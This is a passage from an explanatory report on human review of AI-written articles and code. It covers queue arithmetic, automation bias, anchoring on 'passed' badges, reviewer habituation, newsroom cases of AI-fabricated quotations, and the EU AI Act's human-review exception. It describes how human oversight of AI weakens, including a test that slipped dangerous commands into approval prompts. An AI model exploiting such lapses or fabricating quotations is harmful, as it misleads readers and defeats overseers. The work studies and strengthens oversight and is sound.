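A random sample is also no more likely to include an important claim than a minor one. It would be better to always check the headline figure and any claim that could hurt someone, and to sample the rest at random. The software should choose that sample after the draft is finished, because an editor would probably pick the claims that are easiest to look up.

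### When the queue grows without limit

An AI can produce more drafts tomorrow by running more copies of a program, while the number of reviewers stays the same. Take an illustrative newsroom in which one editor needs an average of 20 minutes per article and can therefore review three an hour. If μ is the number of articles the editor can review in an hour and λ is the number that arrive, the average time from submission to decision is

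1 / (μ − λ) hours

This is a standard result for a single queue in which drafts arrive at random and review times vary a lot.

| Drafts arriving per hour | Share of the editor's time in use | Average time to a decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 50% | 40 minutes |
| 2.4 | 80% | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| 2.7 | 90% | 3 hours 20 minutes |
| 2.85 | 95% | 6 hours 40 minutes |
| 3 or more | 100% | Grows without limit |

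Waits become serious well before the editor runs out of time. If drafts arrive at 2.85 an hour instead of 2.7, the editor receives about one more a day and the average wait doubles. At four an hour, six drafts are left over at the end of each six-hour day, and 30 are waiting after five days.

Drafts returned for changes add to the editor's load because they have to be reviewed again. If 2.8 new drafts arrive each hour, the editor can just keep up by approving them all. If the editor returns one in ten for changes and each resubmitted draft takes as long as a new one, the load rises to 2.8 / 0.9, or about 3.1 drafts an hour, and the queue grows without limit. Strict review can therefore overload an editor who could keep up if they approved everything.

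Automatic checkers save time only if people can handle their output. The best system in Litvak's test made 512 comments on ten papers, and nobody established how many were right. At one minute per comment, reading them would take about 51 minutes per paper.

More drafts can also mean more checking even when only one person is involved. Trattner used to write three to five versions of a grant proposal, according to *Tεχνητή νοημοσύνη* (2026), a report in the Greek newspaper Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος on another of Trattner's essays. This year, Trattner produced more than 100 versions with an AI assistant, and most of the work was verification.

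In practice, reviewers keep queues like these from growing forever by reading faster. An editor who cuts each review from 20 minutes to 10 can handle six articles an hour, so the backlog disappears. But at 46 seconds a claim, the editor now checks 13 claims per article instead of 26. The approval records look the same as before, and managers may see the shorter queue as an improvement. A publisher can prevent this by capping the number of drafts waiting for review and pausing the AI author when the queue is full. It should also record how long each review took.

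### Ways to spend limited time

#### Give risky articles more time

Suppose an editor has six hours to review 28 drafts, four of them about medicine. Dividing the time equally gives each draft about 13 minutes. If the editor instead spends an hour on each medical draft and five minutes on each of the other 24, the medical drafts get a proper check, but the rest get little more than a look for contradictions.

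Large news organisations already sort AI work by risk, mostly by limiting what the AI may do. *AI is reshaping newsrooms, but not in the same way* (Bucy and Jalalian Ebrahimi, 2026) compares the public policies of three of them. The BBC uses AI for specific, low-risk tasks such as summaries and translation, and requires human review. The Guardian limits it to support work such as transcription. Reuters uses it to speed up financial reporting, and its journalists verify all AI-generated content before publication.

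The Belgian publisher Mediahuis has tried sorting stories by type. Tobitt's *Mediahuis trials use of AI agents to carry out ‘first-line’ news reporting* describes an experiment in which AI agents write routine news and check it for legal problems and factual errors. A person then reviews and publishes the finished story. Mediahuis hopes this will leave its 2,000 journalists more time for interviews and original reporting.

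Risk tiers can miss serious errors because these also turn up in articles that look harmless. In September 2023 VG published an AI-written summary saying the footballer Erling Haaland had been shot. According to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος, Haaland had only posed as a Viking for a photographer, and the model had misread a word. Most editors would have put a sports story about a photo shoot in the lowest tier. An editor now reads every summary at the newspapers Trattner works with.

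A publisher should therefore assign tiers by what the draft says as well as its subject. Software can assign the top tier to any text that mentions a death, a crime, an illness or someone's money, even if the text comes from the sports desk.

#### Link every claim to its source

An editor saves time if each claim in the draft links to the passage that supports it. In an experiment by Irons and colleagues, showing people the relevant paragraphs instead of the full article cut the time per answer by 28%, and they caught at least as many errors. For statistics, the link should lead to the data. Participants in a study by Nguyen-Truong and colleagues relied mainly on charts to check the AI's conclusions.

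An editor who reads only the selected passages can miss context. "Relapses fell by 12%" might appear in a passage when, according to the next page of the trial report, the result applied only to men. In the experiment, people who had only the paragraphs also rejected 16% of the right answers, perhaps because the paragraphs didn't contain enough to confirm them. For lists and summaries, people who read the full article were more accurate than those who had the AI explanation. They were also more accurate than those who had the paragraphs, though that difference could have been due to chance.

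The link should therefore open the whole source at the relevant passage. Any AI-written explanation should appear only after the editor has recorded a verdict.

#### Ask earlier about plans and sources

A gate before drafting gives an editor the best chance to catch an unfair choice of sources, especially if the system also shows which sources it found and rejected. If an AI author proposes five sources for the trial article and four are press releases from the manufacturer, the editor can see the problem in seconds. In the finished article, those four may look like independent support.

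The publisher can catch predictable omissions by listing what every article of a given type must include. For a medical trial, that might be the number of patients, the side effects and who funded it. Software can reject a draft if any of these fields is empty. This is likely to work better than reminding the reviewer, since Cochrane found that emails asking peer reviewers to use a reporting checklist probably made little or no difference to how complete the papers were.

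With an early gate, the editor spends some time on articles that may never run. An editor who has already approved the sources may also trust the article too much and miss that the AI took the wrong figure from one of them.

#### Read only what changed

After the first full review, the editor can read only the differences between revisions, which is usually enough for a small correction.

When later reviews show the editor only what has changed, any error missed in the first review stays in the text. If the editor caught 74% of the errors in that review, the other 26% will still be there after ten more approvals, and the approval history will make the report look unusually well checked.

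For a report that could do real harm, a second person should read the whole final revision without seeing the first editor's notes. If each person catches 74% of errors and their misses are independent, about 7% of the original errors will remain (0.26 × 0.26). The true share is probably higher, because an error that is hard for one editor to see is often hard for another.

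## Why reviewers approve errors, and what reduces it

Lack of time explains only some of the errors that reviewers approve. People also accept wrong statements when they have the source open and no deadline. Psychologists have described several reasons for this, and all of them may affect an editor working through a queue of AI-written articles.

### Accepting the machine's answer

**Automation bias** is the tendency to accept a machine's output or verdict without enough independent checking. Researchers first described it in aviation, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of work on AI and doctors' reasoning.

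Reviewers approve errors partly because correcting them takes effort. For *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check carbon dioxide figures that an AI had supposedly copied from company reports. Participants who had to correct the wrong figures they flagged accepted more wrong figures than those who only had to flag them. Sceptics of AI caught errors more reliably than enthusiasts, and attitude to AI predicted performance better than any demographic factor. Bonuses for accuracy had no consistent effect.

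On many approval screens, "approve" takes one click but "reject" opens a form. A publisher can even out the effort by asking for a sentence either way, such as one naming the claims the editor checked before approving.

Experts are also susceptible, though probably less than these volunteers. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, then saw an AI's estimate. In 67 of 560 assessments with AI advice, they changed their judgement of whether the share was above 25%. They corrected a mistake in 29 cases and abandoned a correct judgement in 38, or about 7% of all assessments. The AI was right in some of the 560, so the rate when its advice was wrong must have been higher.

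*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine used paid online workers who had no stake in the tasks. When experts did their real work, the bias was much weaker or absent. People also reject correct AI advice. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), both members of the public and a group from the US Military Academy did this more often than they followed wrong advice.

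An editor checking a health story is more like those experts than like an online volunteer, so the most alarming laboratory figures probably overstate the problem in a good newsroom. But approving a false paragraph is a worse mistake than rejecting a sound one, because the false paragraph reaches readers, whereas the rejection only leads to some rewriting.

### Anchoring on a score or a "passed" badge

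People's judgements drift towards the first number or verdict they see. Tversky and Kahneman described this effect, called anchoring, in 1974. On a review screen, the anchor could be a quality score of 92 or a green badge saying "passed".

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes the clearest experiment, by Dratsch and colleagues. They showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a category supposedly suggested by a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

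| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The gap is between results with right suggestions and results with wrong ones, so part of it comes from the help the right suggestions gave. Even so, very experienced radiologists misjudged more than half of the cases where the displayed category was wrong.

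Seeing a verdict may influence reviewers more than whether it is labelled "AI". *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all the advice, but some of it was labelled as coming from an AI. Wrong advice lowered accuracy under either label. A colleague's approval could therefore sway an editor just as a badge does.

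*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe et al., 2026) studied what people do after a "passed" result. Each of 36 participants had an AI agent write the code for six small programming tasks. In two of the tasks, the code had an error that the automatic checks missed, so the screen reported a pass. Participants had been warned in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functions, but they still missed the error in 43 of 71 cases. In 34 of those 43, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

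People were almost as confident when they missed an error as when they fixed it, so a publisher would learn little from asking editors how sure they are. The time they spent was a better guide. They averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the error and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it, though some of the extra time presumably went on the repair. More skilled people also did better, with advanced programmers fixing 57% of the errors and beginners 17%, but frequent users of AI agents did no better than others.

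Dissanayake and colleagues didn't test the same faulty code without a pass badge, so we don't know how many of the misses the badge caused, but it clearly didn't prompt people to look further. A badge is also only as informative as the checker behind it. The weak checker in Alpay and Alpay's tests would have put a green tick on nearly every unsupported answer.

### Mistaking fluent prose for accuracy

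Editors are suspicious of clumsy writing but not of smooth writing. This is a rough but usable guide with human authors, because someone who has muddled the facts often writes a muddled paragraph. But a language model can write as clearly about an invented trial as about a real one.

When Hazra and colleagues had experts edit research abstracts, the experts changed the AI-written ones less and felt more confident about them, mainly because they found them easier to read. Making fewer changes could be reasonable if the abstracts needed less work, but it is a problem when reviewers rely on ease of reading instead of checking.

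A ready answer also makes people less willing to admit ignorance. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), participants could decline to answer, but those with access to AI advice almost never did. The advice was usually wrong, so they became less accurate, while their confidence rose to about two and a half times the level without AI. An "abstain" button on the review screen may therefore get little use when the editor needs it. Rewards for accuracy led participants to override the AI more often, unlike the bonuses in the experiment by Beck and colleagues, so the evidence on paying people to be careful is mixed.

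The link between fluency and automation bias is still partly conjecture. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls it plausible but found no study that tested it directly.

### Losing attention when errors are rare

In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth showed that people watching for rare signals miss more of them as time passes. When errors are rare, editors also learn, wrongly, that approving articles without reading them is safe. If one article in 100 contains a serious mistake, an editor who approves everything unread will be right 99 times out of 100, and may not hear about the mistake for months.

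An obvious failure can restore attention, but perhaps not for long. In interviews before their experiment, one person told Dissanayake and colleagues that an AI's citation of a nonexistent article "snapped me out of it". In the experiment, some tasks had an error that the automatic checks caught. Participants resolved 12 of 24 hidden errors that came in the next task, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between.

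Those 11 cases came from only six people, and the tasks varied a lot in difficulty, though the gap remained after adjusting for difficulty. Across the whole experiment, people did no better on hidden errors after seeing a visible failure. A newsroom that warns staff after each embarrassing correction has little reason to expect the effect to last.

### Approving out of habit

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. Users accepted 93% of these requests according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to the company's later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

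A high approval rate doesn't by itself show carelessness. Most of the commands were probably safe, and if 97% were safe, a perfect reviewer would also approve 97%. The same users rejected 39% of the agent's plans, so they don't approve everything. Plans may need changes more often, but they also arrive less often and give the user something substantial to read.

Anthropic ran a test with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

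The company published these results to explain why it was replacing most permission requests with an automatic check, so it had an interest in human review looking bad. The testers also weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose. An editor whose name is on the article would surely do better than 13.6%. The decline over a session is harder to dismiss, because the testers had equally little at stake at the start.

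Reviewers can also develop a habit of approving over months. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed AI-written code on GitHub, covering 11,429 reviews between January and July 2025. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Comments per review fell by 22% from people's first reviews to their latest. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so reviewers hadn't simply become more lenient toward all code.

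Reviewers approve more AI-written code as they gain experience with it. Yu and colleagues think habit is the most likely explanation, partly because reviewers also commented less. But better code would also attract fewer comments, and the AI systems received updates during the months studied. The researchers didn't measure code quality directly and acknowledge that they can't rule out an improvement. *Beyond Lexical Metrics*, a follow-up on the same data by Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), found no decline in how specific or constructive the remaining comments were. It remains unclear whether reviewers are wrong to approve more of the code.

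### Four published failures

Public accounts of errors usually say much more about what went wrong in the writing than about who checked the text.

On 13 February 2026 the technology site Ars Technica published a story with invented quotations attributed to Scott Shambaugh, an engineer. The site retracted the story after Shambaugh pointed out that the quotations weren't real. Harrison Dupré reports what happened in *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI Controversy Involving Fabricated Quotes*, based on the explanation of Benj Edwards, who co-wrote the story. Edwards said he was ill and turned to ChatGPT when an AI tool failed to extract exact quotations, and that paraphrases of Shambaugh's words then ended up in the story as quotations. He also said that people had written the text and that his co-author had no role in the error. The editor-in-chief called it a "serious failure of our standards".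 Neither Edwards nor the editor-in-chief said whether an editor had compared the quotations with their source.

In the New York Times case, the paper printed an AI summary as a quotation from Pierre Poilievre, in which he appeared to call politicians who had changed parties "turncoats". The article appeared on 14 April 2026 and the correction on 1 May, according to Pixel Envy's *The New York Times Published an A.I.-Fabricated Quote Attributed to Pierre Poilievre*. The editors' note, which Willison (2026) reproduced, says that the reporter failed to check the AI's output but doesn't mention any check by an editor. The paper declined to add anything when Setty asked, but it reminded freelance contributors of its rules.

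AI may not have caused the errors in One Sheet, a newsletter from the media site Mediaite. Semafor reported that the newsletter had repeatedly credited quotations and facts to the wrong people, and that the media company Status had accused it of inventing a quotation from a Status journalist. The newsletter's author, Colby Hall, said he used AI only to copy-edit and organise, and blamed mistakes in a spreadsheet of source notes. Mediaite suspended Hall pending an investigation. Semafor didn't report whether anyone else read the newsletter before it went out.

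OpenAI's withdrawn mathematics manuscripts differ from all of these because the company said from the start that some of the work might be wrong. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), OpenAI posted the manuscripts on 6 October and withdrew three the next day. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one, and two others depended on the same construction. The company revised another 14.

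Accounts conflict over who found the error. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* says OpenAI credited an internal audit, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts. OpenAI had described the manuscripts as raw research data. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results came with a proof that a computer could check, and that OpenAI had warned that the results were at different stages of verification. None of these accounts says who had read the three manuscripts before their release. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, thought OpenAI should have announced the computer-checked results first.

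#### A list of failures has no denominator

These cases can't show how often human review fails. Tobitt's list of AI mistakes in journalism doesn't include the number of AI-assisted articles that appeared without a mistake, and it can't include errors that nobody has noticed. It also leaves out most of the errors that reviewers caught, because newsrooms have little reason to announce them, although Tobitt mentions that commissioning editors sometimes catch fake journalists before publication.

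*AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) examined 100 newspaper articles that a detector had labelled AI-generated and 100 that it had labelled human-written. The researchers found at least one invented claim, such as a false quotation or wrong statistic, in 41% of the first group and 5% of the second. They couldn't see which articles an editor had reviewed, so these figures don't measure how well reviewers caught errors.

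Of the 722 manuscripts in OpenAI's release, three (0.4%) were withdrawn, and 2.4% were either withdrawn or revised. These figures count only the problems found within about a day, and mathematicians expected to find more.

### Does a human reviewer make a bad system look safe?

Ben Green made the best-known case against relying on human oversight in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), which examined 41 policies that require a person to oversee an algorithm's decisions. Green argues that most of the evidence contradicts the policies' assumption that people can recognise and correct the algorithm's mistakes.

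The requirement can then do harm by making a flawed system look safe, so an agency can adopt it without having to defend it. If the system later hurts someone, the agency and the company that sold it can blame the employee who approved the decision. Green would require agencies to justify using the algorithm at all and to provide evidence that the proposed oversight works, with public review of both before adoption.

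The argument applies fairly well to publishing, where "an editor approves every article" sounds reassuring even when the editor gets 200 drafts a day. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) similarly argues that if people approve an AI agent's actions as a formality, the agent has more autonomy in practice than it has under the policy.

In three of the published cases, one person was publicly blamed. Ars Technica dismissed its reporter, Mediaite suspended its author, and the New York Times said what its reporter should have done. But all three had worked on the text themselves and were in a good position to check it. Green's criticism applies more strongly to an editor who approves a stream of articles written by other people's software.

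Imperfect review can still stop many errors. *For the record*, a review of AI note-taking in healthcare, cites a study of medical notes produced by speech recognition, in which 63.6% of the notes had a clinically significant error before human review and 7.8% did afterwards. Publishers have good reason to keep a check that effective, even if it is imperfect. However, checking a note against a recording or a remembered consultation is much easier than checking an article that an AI researched alone.

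Another reply is that somebody has to be responsible. A named approver knows in advance that they will have to answer for the text, and a reader who finds an error has someone to ask. This is a good reason to keep the approver, but it also creates obligations for the employer. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) holds that effective oversight requires information about what the system is doing, and the ability and resources to intervene. An editor who can't see the sources, or who gets into trouble for delaying an article, is responsible for the text without having what they need to oversee it.

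Green's proposal is compatible with both replies, since it allows oversight if there is evidence that it works. A publisher can produce that evidence by measuring how many errors its reviewers catch. Few will want to, particularly if the law rewards them simply for having a reviewer.

### What reduces the errors

#### Planting test errors

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* recommends occasionally giving reviewers a proposal that is wrong but harmless, and blocking it before it takes effect. A publisher could put an altered draft in the queue once a week and mark its package so that the publication check refuses it even if the reviewer approves it.

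The tests have to be hard enough. Litvak's first set of planted errors was so easy that AI reviewers caught nearly all of them, and the test became useful only when text was deleted. The tests also have to include many errors. If an editor catches 15 of 20 planted errors, the measured rate is 75%, but the 95% interval runs from about 53% to 89%. That is too wide to rank individual editors, though pooling a team's results over a year would give a decent estimate.

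Testing may also make people more careful, but this is less certain. Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants their results after the first three tasks, and the share of hidden errors they resolved rose from 28% to 51% in the next three. Every participant saw their results, so practice could explain some or all of the improvement. The effect of a visible failure seemed to fade quickly, so frequent small tests are probably better than an annual exercise.

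#### Hiding the score until the reviewer has judged

The review screen can hide the automated score until the editor has recorded a verdict, then show the score and let the editor reconsider. The publisher should keep both verdicts to see how often editors change their minds after seeing the score, and whether the changes are improvements.

The indirect evidence for this is fairly good. The radiologists saw the AI's suggestion with the mammogram and did very badly when it was wrong. The pathology experts gave their own estimate before seeing the AI's and rarely abandoned a correct one. But the tasks were too different to compare properly, and the pathology experts still changed their estimates for the worse more often than for the better.

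Hiding scores only some of the time could lead reviewers to miss more errors. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), a study of medical staff, found that withholding an AI's uncertain predictions reduced harm overall but increased false negatives, meaning problems that people missed. An editor who learns that the system displays a warning whenever it is confident may assume that no warning means no error. The screen should therefore hide every score at first, including the warnings.

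Delaying a warning until the editor has judged the text unaided takes some extra time, because a warning can point straight to the error. Showing the warning immediately may be worth the risk for a routine sports summary. Waiting is most justified for a medical claim that the editor has the expertise to judge alone.

#### Requiring a link from each claim to its source

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer more to AI as its output gets harder to check. The experiment by Irons and colleagues showed that links to the relevant passages make checking easier. AI-written explanations are a poor substitute for these links because, according to the medical review, they don't reliably reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice.

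Software can do most of the checking of quotations. It can require every quotation to link to a stored transcript or recording and reject any whose words don't appear there. A search of Poilievre's speech for the supposed quotation would have found no match, and the same test would have flagged a paraphrase of Shambaugh. The link must be to an original source, because a quotation linked to a reporter's notes will pass if the notes already contain the AI's version.

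#### Limiting approvals per day

The fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's test is the best available evidence for a limit, although the testers were approving single commands, not whole articles. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues more generally that every request uses up some of a reviewer's attention, so requesting approval for everything leads to worse decisions about the things that matter.

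Asking for approval less often means deciding what needs it, and people disagree on that too. When reviewers in the same study labelled 125 agent actions as risky or safe, their agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A newsroom that sends only "risky" articles to an editor will have similar disputes over which articles qualify.

None of this research tested a daily cap on editors, so any particular number is a guess. A publisher can set its own cap by comparing how many planted errors its editors catch in the first and last hours of their day. Once an editor reaches the cap, the remaining drafts have to wait, because publishing them automatically or giving them to a colleague who has already worked a full day would defeat the cap's purpose.

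Yu and colleagues suggest two measures that take less effort: rotating reviewers and rechecking long runs of approvals. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) adds that falling review time with an unchanged approval rate is a warning sign to monitor. These ideas are sensible but are only proposals, and a fast run of approvals may only mean that the drafts were good.

#### Adding an independent second reviewer

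A second reviewer helps only with errors that the first one misses. Suppose each reviewer misses a share m of the errors, and ρ measures how far their misses overlap, from 0 if they are independent to 1 if they are identical. The share that both miss is

m² + ρ × m × (1 − m)

If an article collection contains 100 errors and each reviewer catches 80, then m is 0.2 and the results are as follows.

| Overlap of misses (ρ) | Errors the second reviewer adds | Errors both miss |
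|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 4 |
| 0.25 | 12 | 8 |
| 0.5 | 8 | 12 |
| 0.75 | 4 | 16 |
| 1 | 0 | 20 |

Both reviewers are equally good in every row. If their misses are independent, the second reviewer catches four-fifths of the errors that the first one missed. If they miss the same errors, the second review catches nothing new, but having two approvals on record still makes the article look safer.

In Litvak's tests of AI reviewers, running the same model on the same papers three times found no additional errors. Combining different companies' models caught 20 more errors than the best model alone, but every system missed the seven deletions. If the 11 systems Litvak lists had missed errors independently, the chance that any error would get past all 11 would have been about 1.5%.

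The overlap among human reviewers is harder to measure, but a publisher can avoid making it worse. People anchor on human advice as well as on machine advice, which is another reason to hide the first reviewer's verdict from the second. Giving the reviewers different tasks also helps. If two health editors both read the trial article for sense, neither may notice that it omits a side effect. Instead, one editor could check every figure against the trial report, while a statistician reads the report before the article and lists what the article should include. An AI checker can also help, preferably one built on a different model from the AI author.

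## What counts as human review in law and in editorial rules

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(4) of the EU's AI Act has required a label on AI-generated text that informs the public about matters of public interest. A publisher can leave the label off if the text has undergone human review or editorial control and somebody holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. The Act doesn't define "human review", so publishers have to look elsewhere to find out what kind of review qualifies.

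### When a text needs a label

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) go through the rule part by part. A publisher can turn them into five questions:

1. Did the organisation use AI to generate or alter the text? A newspaper answers for its own staff and freelancers. A platform that only hosts other people's articles isn't covered.
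2. Can a fairly large and open-ended group of people read it? An article behind a paywall counts, but a memo on a company's internal network doesn't.
3. Does it inform the public about a matter of public interest? Politics, health, consumer safety and scientific developments open to public debate all qualify.
4. Has it undergone human review or editorial control?
5. Does a person or organisation hold editorial responsibility for it?

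If the first three answers are yes, the text needs a label unless the last two are also yes. A separate exception covers uses of AI that the law authorises for fighting crime.

The article about the medical trial clearly meets the first three conditions. So does an AI-written summary of a reporter's own story about a town council, which means the summaries many newspapers now generate need either a review or a label. The rule does not cover a fantasy novel or a news summary that a chatbot shows only to the person who asked for it. It does cover publishers outside the EU if they foresee that people in the EU will use the text.

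The label has to be visible by the time a reader first sees the text, for example beside the headline. A line in the terms of use isn't enough. A publisher that breaks the rule risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two amounts.

For text, the date of publication decides whether the rule applies. An article that an AI wrote in July needs no label if a newspaper published it on 1 August, but it does if the newspaper published it on 3 August, unless it qualifies for the exception. For images, audio and video, the date of generation decides, as the law firm Faegre Drinker points out in *EU AI Act* (2026). The transition period that ran until 2 December 2026 covered only the machine-readable marks that makers of existing AI systems have to add to their output, not the publishers'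 duty to label.

### Binding law, guidance and a voluntary code

Three documents with different legal force cover the exception. Orrick's *EU AI Act* (2026), a law firm's guide, compares them.

| Document | Date | Legal force | What it adds on human review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 50(4) of the AI Act | Applies from 2 August 2026 | Binding | The exception itself, without a definition of review |
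| Commission Guidelines | 20 July 2026 | Not binding | What does and doesn't count as review |
| Code of Practice | Final version 10 June 2026 | Voluntary | The policies and records that signatories need |

Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, and it could find the Commission's Guidelines too strict or too lenient. Unless it does, the national authorities that enforce the rule will probably follow the Guidelines.

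Independent experts wrote the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026). According to Morais Leitão's *Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), the Commission found the Code adequate on 8 July, and the board of EU member states endorsed that opinion the next day. Signing the Code makes compliance easier to demonstrate but isn't conclusive evidence of it, and authorities can still investigate what a signatory does.

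Publishers that don't sign the Code have to show that their own measures are adequate, and the European Commission suggests that they compare those measures with the Code's. They can also expect more requests for information.

On 18 November the European Commission (2026) listed 219 signatories to the part of the Code that covers labelling. They include the Lithuanian news sites Delfi, 15min and Lrytas and several Greek ones, but most are companies in other fields, such as Lufthansa. News publishers have less reason to sign, because they can already rely on their existing editorial processes under the Guidelines.

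### What the review has to consist of

The European Commission describes two routes to the exception. Human review means that one or more people with relevant knowledge deliberately examine the substance of the text and at least check its facts. Editorial control means that a responsible editor or editorial body has and uses the authority to approve, change or reject the text based on its substance.

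A health editor who compares the trial article with the trial report would meet either description. A sports editor covering the night shift might lack the knowledge that human review requires, but could still exercise editorial control by checking the sources and holding the article back if something looked wrong.

Some common practices don't qualify:

- checking only spelling and grammar
- having an editorial policy without applying it to the text
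- leaving the review to software
- approving the text without engaging with its substance

In one of the Commission's examples, one AI writes articles, another reviews them, and a human editor then checks the grammar. Those articles need a label, however good the second AI is.

The final Guidelines are stricter than the draft that the European Commission (2026) published for consultation in May. The draft mentioned fact-checking only as part of editorial control, and its list of inadequate checks didn't include automated review. It also had no rule about changes made after approval. Under the final version, the exception no longer applies if AI makes a substantive change after an editor has signed off.

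The Guidelines don't say how much fact-checking is enough, or whether an editor may check only a sample of the claims in a long report. They also don't require the check to catch every error. If a competent editor examines an article properly but misses an error, the editor has still reviewed it, and the article can lawfully be published without a label.

The second condition, editorial responsibility, means ultimate legal responsibility for publication. The publishing company can hold this responsibility, so readers may never learn who reviewed an article. But the publisher must make the identity and contact details of the responsible company, person or office easy to find.

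### What records a publisher has to keep

The first draft of the Code, from December 2025, would have required something close to an approval record for each text. The experts dropped most of that requirement in the March 2026 draft and cut more of it in the final version.

| Requirement | December 2025 draft | March 2026 draft | Final Code, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name, role and contact details of whoever holds editorial responsibility | Yes | Yes | Yes |
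| Overview of the review process and the staff assigned to it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Date of review and approval | Yes | No | No |
| Reference to the final approved version | Yes | No | No |
| Documentation that texts underwent review | Yes | Yes | No, a policy is enough |

Under the final European Commission text, signatories don't have to document individual reviews, though they may record more. Media companies that already follow editorial standards under media law can use their existing procedures. The March draft also offered this option, in a looser form.

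A publisher therefore doesn't have to identify the version that its editor approved. Even under the December draft, a file name or a web address would have been enough, and both stay the same when somebody edits the text. If a newspaper had recorded the trial article's web address at 10:02, that address would have led to revision 8 four minutes later. A content hash would have met the draft's requirement and also identified the approved text.

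By June the Code no longer called for a reference to the approved version, but in July the Commission's Guidelines made the exception depend on whether AI had changed the text after approval. A publisher can't show that nothing changed unless it knows what the editor approved. Any publisher relying on the exception should therefore keep a full approval record and note which facts the reviewer checked.

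### Three cases

The rule is easiest to test on the trial article, in which revision 7 correctly gives the cut in relapses as 12%. In each case, a newspaper in the EU publishes the article and holds editorial responsibility for it.

| What happened | Does the exception apply? | Would the Code's minimum records show it? |
|---|---|---|
| The health editor checked the facts and edited the text | Yes | No, only that the newspaper has a review process |
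| An editor skimmed it for ten seconds and clicked "approve" | No | No |
| The editor reviewed revision 7, then an AI changed 12% to 21% | No | No |

#### A full edit

The health editor spends an hour on the article, compares each figure with the trial report, and rewrites a paragraph that overstates the result. The exception is meant for this kind of review, so the newspaper can publish without a label even though an AI wrote most of the words. A good internal policy might require a second reader for the editor's rewriting, but the Act doesn't.

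#### A ten-second skim

An editor reading at a normal speed of about 240 words a minute gets through 40 words in ten seconds, roughly the headline and the first sentence. Nobody could check the facts of a medical article in that time, so a ten-second approval is cursory and the article needs a label.

It is hard to prove that an editor approved an article without properly reviewing it. Even if the system records how long each review took, the editor might have read the article on paper before opening the approval screen. The Guidelines set no minimum time, and a sensible authority would look at a pattern over many articles before drawing conclusions from one.

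#### An approved text that changes before publication

When the AI copy-editing program changes the approved 12% to 21%, the change is substantive because it alters what the article claims, so the exception no longer applies. The newspaper has published a text without the required label and may not know it. An honest mistake is still a breach, but authorities can consider whether a breach was negligent or intentional when they set a fine.

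Smaller changes are harder to classify. The European Commission first refers to any use of AI to "modify, supplement, or reformulate" approved content, then says that a substantive intervention voids the exception. Together, these sentences probably allow an AI to correct a misspelt word after approval. Stephenson Harwood, a law firm, also reads the rule as covering only material changes. A publisher that wants to rely on this reading needs a way to tell a spelling correction from a new claim.

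The Guidelines don't cover changes that people make after approval. If an editor approves a figure of 12% and a colleague then mistypes it as 21%, the newspaper could argue that the exception still holds, because no AI intervened after the approval. The error would do the same harm if an AI had made it, but the rule treats the two cases differently because it is meant to tell people where a text came from.

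Publishing revision 8 with a label would comply with Article 50(4) but leave the wrong figure in place. The European Commission says the label isn't meant to indicate whether the content is trustworthy.

### Does the exception reward nominal review?

A publisher that expects labels to put readers off has an incentive to claim that it reviewed everything. Suppose two websites publish the same unchecked AI articles. One labels them honestly, while the other has an employee click "approve" on each and publishes them without labels. The second site has broken the rule but looks more trustworthy, and the Code doesn't call for records that would expose it. Green similarly warns that a human reviewer can make a bad system look safe.

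The law firm Faegre Drinker calls the exception narrow and advises that routine or pro-forma review won't suffice. But a strict definition of review does little if nobody can find out whether a review met it.

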